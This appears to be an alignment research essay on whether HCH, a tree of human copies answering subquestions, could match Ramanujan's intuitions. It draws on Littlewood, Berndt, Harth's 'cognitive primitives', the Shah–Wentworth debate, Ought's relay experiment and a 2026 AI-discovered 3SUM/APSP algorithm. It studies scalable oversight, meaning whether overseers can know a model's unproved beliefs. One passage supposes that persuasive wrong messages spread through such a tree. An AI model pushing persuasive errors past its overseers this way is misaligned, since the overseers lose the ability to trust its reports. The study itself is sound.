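In India, Ramanujan had conjectured that the first term was a very good approximation, and he and Hardy proved this without much difficulty. They then added further terms. Ramanujan kept insisting that there must be a much better formula, with an error that stayed bounded as *n* grew. A numerical test at 100 and 200 gave astonishingly good results. The next step was to let the number of terms grow with *n*, which needed methods that Littlewood thought Ramanujan could not have found alone. This step worked only if each term had exactly the right form, including the −1/24 and the d/dn, and would have failed with many other forms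 that are almost as accurate for large *n*.

Littlewood couldn't see how Ramanujan knew that such a formula existed. The theoretical insight required was hardly credible, and numerical evidence could not have suggested the formula unless Ramanujan already had the right form. Littlewood concluded that Ramanujan found the form in "a single stroke of insight".

This is an argument by elimination, and it may leave out a possibility. In his first letter to Hardy, in January 1913, Ramanujan had claimed a similar formula for the coefficients of another series, 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …). He wrote that the coefficient of xⁿ is the whole number nearest to

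(1/(4n)) · (cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)).

This equals half of d/dn [sinh(π√n)/(π√n)]. Since sinh grows exponentially, the expression has almost the same form as the first term of the partition formula. So more than a year before he reached Cambridge, Ramanujan had the d/dn and believed that rounding a formula of this kind could give exact values. The −1/24 also has a natural source in the Dedekind eta function, which has an exponent of 1/24 in its definition and is closely related to the series whose coefficients are the partition numbers. In *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt*, an interview by Rao, Berndt called that function central to much of Ramanujan's work on partitions.

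None of this shows how Ramanujan combined the pieces, and Hardy, who knew far more of the relevant theory, hadn't done it himself. But the last step may have been much smaller than Littlewood supposed.

The mathematician Mark Kac drew a more general distinction between "ordinary geniuses" and "magicians". An ordinary genius is someone we could equal if we were many times better. Once we understand what they did, we feel we could have done it too. With a magician, we can understand the result and still have no idea how they found it. Ramanujan's biographer Robert Kanigel applied this distinction to him, according to the Patheos post *"The Man Who Knew Infinity" (Part Two)* (2021), though the quoted passage from Kac does not name Ramanujan.

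If Kac's division between ordinary geniuses and magicians is real, it matters for HCH, because a larger tree might match an ordinary genius, who is only "many times better" than the rest of us, but not a magician. However, Kac's test depends on what the rest of us can follow, so a mathematician who erased his working from the slate would look like a magician even if every step had been routine.

### Finding and checking

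Berndt counted 3,254 results in the notebooks. He worked for about a year on a single chapter of 87 results, and a former student had to prove three of them. He took more than 20 years to finish all the notebooks, with help from many others and from notes left by two earlier mathematicians. This supports Zhu's concession that explicit reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results.

Verifying Ramanujan's results doesn't show that the people who did so could have found them. In the street puzzle, two sums are enough to confirm that 288 and 204 are right, but someone without those numbers needs either Pell's equation or many trials. The gap between checking and finding is wider for an identity, because whoever finds it has to choose which two expressions to compare from an unlimited number.

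For the hardest modular equations, Berndt had to use modular forms. These functions have so much symmetry that two of the same kind are equal everywhere if enough of their first coefficients agree. A mathematician can therefore prove an identity by showing that both sides are modular forms of the same kind and then comparing finitely many coefficients. The proof is sound, but it starts from the finished identity and doesn't show why anyone would have thought of it. Berndt was reluctant to use the method because Ramanujan hadn't worked that way.

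Independent discovery is better evidence that others could have found a result. The two Rogers–Ramanujan identities are an example. According to one of them, a number has as many partitions with no repeated or consecutive parts as partitions that use only 1, 4, 6, 9, 11, 14 and so on, the numbers one above or one below a multiple of 5. The number 4 has two of the first kind (4 and 3 + 1) and two of the second (4 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1). Ramanujan found both identities but couldn't prove them, and neither could Hardy. According to Quanta Magazine's *Math Is Still Catching Up to the Mysterious Genius of Srinivasa Ramanujan*, L. J. Rogers had proved them 20 years earlier, and Issai Schur discovered them independently during the First World War. Hussein Mourtada, who finds new identities of this sort through algebraic geometry, told the magazine that theory lets "ordinary people like me" reach results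 that Ramanujan could probably have imagined.

Other results were much harder for anyone else to reach. According to Science Musings (1987), other mathematicians had re-derived no more than 20 per cent of the 600 or so equations in the "lost notebook" from Ramanujan's last years by 1976. Berndt told Rao there was one formula he didn't think anyone else would ever have discovered.

Checking also turned up mistakes. The formula in the 1913 letter gives the correct coefficient for every *n* from 1 to 10, but Hardy noted that the general claim is "quite untrue". Ramanujan also wrote, wrongly, that his formula for the number of primes had a negligible error. Anyone can test an identity by calculating both sides to many decimal places, but no amount of calculation settles how an error behaves as numbers grow without limit. Ramanujan was an honest prover, but he was more reliable where someone could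 check his claims, so an overseer who trusted his claims about primes because his identities had held up would have been wrong.

Ramanujan seems to have known that his results needed checking. He told Hardy he was pleased that some of them were already known, because this confirmed them even though his own basis for them was "slender". To match his beliefs, HCH would also have to match this uncertainty.

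### What is left of the third premise

Even if Berndt is right that Ramanujan worked everything out, HCH might be unable to do the same. Ramanujan did every step himself, and he had spent years on a few kinds of formula and had an extraordinary memory for numbers. Someone with that experience might easily decide which form to try next, but that decision might be very hard to hand to a copy who starts fresh with one question.

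This difficulty also arises with other mathematicians. Hardy believed, though without much confidence, that "all mathematicians think, at bottom, in the same kind of way". In *A Mathematical Education*, Littlewood describes a flash of insight he had in 1911. He had a vague idea for a proof when spring cleaning drove him out of his room, and he went for a two-hour walk in the rain. He stopped at a bridge, stared into the stream for several minutes, and became certain that he had the proof. He couldn't get home to check it for another 40 minutes.

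The historical record gives little support to the idea that Ramanujan reasoned in a way no other mathematician could. It is more consistent with Zhu's broader doubt, raised in a parenthesis, about whether verbal breakdowns can reproduce any mathematician's intuitions. Littlewood's idea came after days of ordinary work on the problem, and he could later write out the proof in steps. But he was certain before he did so, and his account doesn't explain how a group of people who each saw part of the problem would have reached the same certainty.

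## Can a tree of people reproduce an expert's judgement?

Littlewood was certain before he could say why, which is not unusual according to Rafael Harth. In *Intuition*, Harth argues against the standard definition of intuition as knowledge gained without conscious reasoning, because it includes things people don't normally call intuition. One example is catching a ball, since the brain works out where the ball will land and nobody is aware of how. Another is 8 × 5, for anyone to whom the answer 40 simply occurs.

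Harth thinks people use the word "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards. Suppose a mathematician feels sure of a conjecture at first sight and, when someone asks why, finds a short proof in two minutes. Before finding the proof, she would attribute her confidence to intuition. Afterwards she would point to the proof, although it can't be what convinced her and has changed only her ability to explain the belief.

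If Harth is right, Ramanujan had no special faculty that the rest of us lack. Harth's conclusion is still closer to bad news for factored cognition than good. He argues that all thinking resembles intuition, because even a careful argument consists of steps that just come to mind. He calls these steps cognitive primitives, a phrase he credits to another researcher, TurnTrout. The brain may do a great deal of work to produce one, but the person sees only the result and can't divide it further.

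People have different primitives. A programmer may know that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while someone else has to double 512, perhaps by doubling 500 and 12 separately. A chess professional looks at a position and sees that it is promising. Ramanujan, on this account, had a very complicated primitive that suggested solutions to a certain class of problems. Zhu's third premise then depends on whether a tree can manage without a primitive that none of its members has.

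### Practice and the ten-minute worker

Primitives usually come from talent and long experience. Harth mentions the popular claim that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours. He doubts the figure is literally true, but says that anything in that range is out of reach for HCH. If 60,000 members of a tree each work for ten minutes, they put in 10,000 hours between them, but none has practised for more than ten minutes.

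The obvious fix is to build the tree from copies of an expert, which Harth accepts would give it a respectable set of primitives to start with. But the set can't grow much, because each copy still starts fresh and stops soon afterwards. The copies will learn a little as they work, but they can't spend years on one kind of formula, as Ramanujan did. So a tree of number theorists would have to rely on a number theorist's hunches at every point, even on problems for which better hunches exist.

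A tree of people can sometimes search instead of relying on hunches. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a tree with 10³⁰ members could follow every line of play for about 20 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and its members would hardly need to judge positions.

Formulas are harder to find by search. The first term of the partition formula takes about 30 symbols to write out in full, not counting brackets. If there are 20 kinds of symbol to choose from, there are about 10³⁹ strings of that length, or a billion for each member of the tree. This is a crude count, since most strings are nonsense and many formulas are equivalent, but it gives a rough idea of how much searching Ramanujan's feeling for form saved him.

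Iterated amplification could supply the missing practice, since the model trains on far more examples than any member of the tree sees. But only the model would then have the new primitives, not the people overseeing it.

### Whether size helps

In August 2022, Rohin Shah warned against relying too much on intuitions about groups, like the one in Zhu's post, to judge what a very large tree could do. He pointed out that after 100 rounds of iterated amplification, with two subquestions per member, the model approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) members, vastly more than any human organisation has ever had. He conceded that the approximation would probably be fairly bad, but he thought a group of that size would have strategies available to it that no human group has.

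Shah was replying to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had just published a deliberately one-sided attack on the whole approach. Wentworth called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". In his experience, bureaucracies' problems get worse as the bureaucracies grow, and he didn't see why this would reverse at some enormous size. Someone could defend any bad idea by supposing it works differently at a scale nobody has tried.

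Wei Dai thought Wentworth was relying too heavily on human institutions. Real employees have different interests and are expensive, so organisations have to economise on them. Neither is true of copies of one person in an imaginary tree. Dai noted that in economists' models of firms and markets, most of the inefficiency comes from participants wanting different things.

Wentworth answered that sharing goals doesn't give people the information they need. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people, most of whom seemed to want the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. Eventually they put a price on risk, and each person paid the house for the risk they took. This saved a lot of argument because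 nobody had to work out how much an outing was worth to someone else.

Dai replied that the work of communicating may not matter much to a tree with unlimited free labour. This seems right about the amount of work, but some of Wentworth's objections get stronger as the tree grows. Suppose a member far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, attaching a persuasive but wrong argument. If every member who reads the message finds it compelling, they will pass it all the way to the top. This can happen without anyone in the tree being selfish. In a tree of 10³⁰ members, a lapse that happens once in a billion answers happens about 10²¹ times, and the most persuasive errors are the ones that spread.

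Shah's argument also depends on what happens in small groups. He accepted that a group of 10³⁰ short-lived workers is a reason for optimism only if a small group does at least slightly better than one worker, and a medium-sized group better than a small one. He could imagine a team of copies of himself doing much better than a single copy if they had time to practise working together. Wentworth agreed that a small team of copies of himself would do better than one, but he imagined that the copies in an actual HCH tree would promptly refuse to take part.

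The two disagreed less about Ramanujan's case. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about dividing up mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. A commenter with a background in hardware design gave a good example of why real-world problems are hard to divide. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and nobody would notice this unless one person understood both the laser and the algorithms. In mathematics, a lemma can state exactly what one worker needs from another, but this only helps once someone has thought of the right lemma.

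### The relay experiment

Ought tested a simple form of divided work from September to November 2018, in an experiment that Buck Shlegeris suggested. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need mathematics and programming. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The answer is p(100) − 1, or 190,569,291, where p is the partition function that Hardy and Ramanujan studied.

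The first player had ten minutes to read the puzzle, make notes in a shared document and write some code. A new player then had ten minutes to continue from the notes and code, and so on until someone found the correct answer. 103 programmers volunteered. Over 48 hours of combined work, they started 40 puzzles and solved four.

A single player would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a puzzle. The relay teams spent an average of 72 minutes on each, which makes their result of four out of 40 look poor. But Ought ran no controlled comparison, and only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players. Ought concluded that, with inexperienced players, the relay is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

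The individual puzzles are more informative than the total. The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours between them and made substantial progress. They failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a long program within ten minutes. On another puzzle, the final answer was off by about one part in a hundred million, which the website counts as wrong.

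One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but didn't say what to do next. The participant made the most progress when someone had already worked out a specific task and left it in the notes. On a puzzle about prime numbers, for example, the task was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which took ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the puzzle.

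The relay was a weak test of HCH. The players worked in a line instead of a tree, and each could see the whole puzzle. They were also different people with little practice at working together, while HCH would use copies of one person who could agree on a method in advance. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or more than 250 hours and 1,500 players. If he was even roughly right, 48 hours spread over 40 puzzles was too little for a conclusive test. The result is slight evidence against the small-group improvement that Shah's argument needs, and almost no evidence about how a group of 10³⁰ would perform.

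### An algorithm that experts had missed

By 2026, an AI had found mathematics that its overseers did not know. One example concerns two standard problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. After decades of trying, nobody had lowered either exponent, and many results in the field depended on the assumption that nobody could.

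The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that describes both assumptions as widely believed. The draft's first reason is that lots of people had worked on the problems without success, which it describes as not mathematical evidence. Zhu's observation that no mathematician since Ramanujan has reasoned like him is the same kind of evidence.

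In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement would save only about one per cent of the steps, even ignoring the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead, but the assumption was that the exponent could not be lowered at all.

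An internal Anthropic model found the central algorithm. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, which were secure only if a related problem was hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It produced 16 million tokens, or word fragments, with no human input along the way.

The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. Each entry is a sum of products, such as p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. The method builds on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, use a small version of it. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then for any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃,

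p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃),

where the sum Σ runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying out the brackets confirms it in a few lines.

This replaces two multiplications with seven for one entry, but the *x*s and *y*s can be anything, so we can choose them to make the six products inside the sum also appear in the formulas for many other entries. Only the last product belongs to a single entry. In one version of Karingula and Lovett's rule, each shared product is used in 81 entries, so computing every entry takes about 1 + 6/81, or 1.07, multiplications per entry instead of 2. Repeating this on larger and larger blocks compounds the reduction. If only some entries are needed, the algorithm also skips every product that none of them uses, which brings the total below one operation per entry of the full table.

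Like many of Ramanujan's identities, this one is easy to check but gives little hint of how anyone would think of it. It was already in the literature, so the model didn't have to generate it. The new step was recognizing that a method built on this particular identity still works after most of its operations are removed.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the model's proof well enough to simplify it and extend it to requests that arrive one at a time. An Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line. But to dominate the model, a tree would also have to take into account the model's unproved beliefs. For example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams leave open whether a similar speed-up exists for a more balanced version of the problem. If the model could reliably guess the answer without a proof, an overseer would need to know that guess,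 even if Christiano would let the overseer trust it based only on the model's track record.

In this sense, systems similar to Zhu's imagined prover now exist, though they don't closely resemble Ramanujan. This model produced a full proof after writing millions of words, which looks more like explicit reasoning than a flash of insight. But the network that wrote those words was trained on far more mathematics than any person could read. On Harth's account, the written steps depend on the model's primitives, and a person following the same steps would not necessarily have thought of the next one.

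### Who divided the problem

Vassilevska Williams later tested how much of the discovery depended on the internal model. She had suspected since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and had an approach for refuting them. She had tried it with one well-known family of identities, and her student Shyan Akmal had tried a few more, but neither had tried Schönhage's. Akmal's notes had been untouched since March 2023.

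She gave two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, the notes and a 1982 paper that contains the right identity, and told them to use the notes and the paper together. Fable refuted the conjectures in 20 minutes and Opus in 27. After a second prompt, each found the key algorithm in under an hour, and the rest follows from known results. With the paper but without the notes, both models failed at the first stage in all three of their attempts.

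This was a small test, with one run per model when the notes were included, and Vassilevska Williams knew the answer when she wrote the prompts. Even so, it separates coming up with a plan from carrying it out, and a tree would need both skills. The public models could carry out the plan only when an expert supplied it, and much the same was true of the relay players and the test for prime numbers. The internal model found the plan by itself, so an AI can have the skill of coming up with one, but that doesn't show whether people could get it by dividing the work.

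The closest thing to a tree here is the "research swarm" of AI agents that Karingula and Lovett used to look for a simpler proof. The agents explored alternative strategies and possible simplifications, while the two mathematicians directed the investigation and judged the arguments. The mathematicians already had a proof to simplify, and they didn't compare the swarm with a single agent, so it is hard to say how much dividing the work helped.

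A tree of unaided people might still have found the algorithm if the person in it were Vassilevska Williams. She already had the approach, and the remaining work would have been easy to divide, with one copy of her working on each known identity. She believes she and her colleagues would have reached the right one if they had kept going. But that tree would succeed because it started with her primitives, including the hunch that the conjectures were false and the idea of how to attack them. A tree of people who had never studied matrix multiplication would have had to find that idea first.
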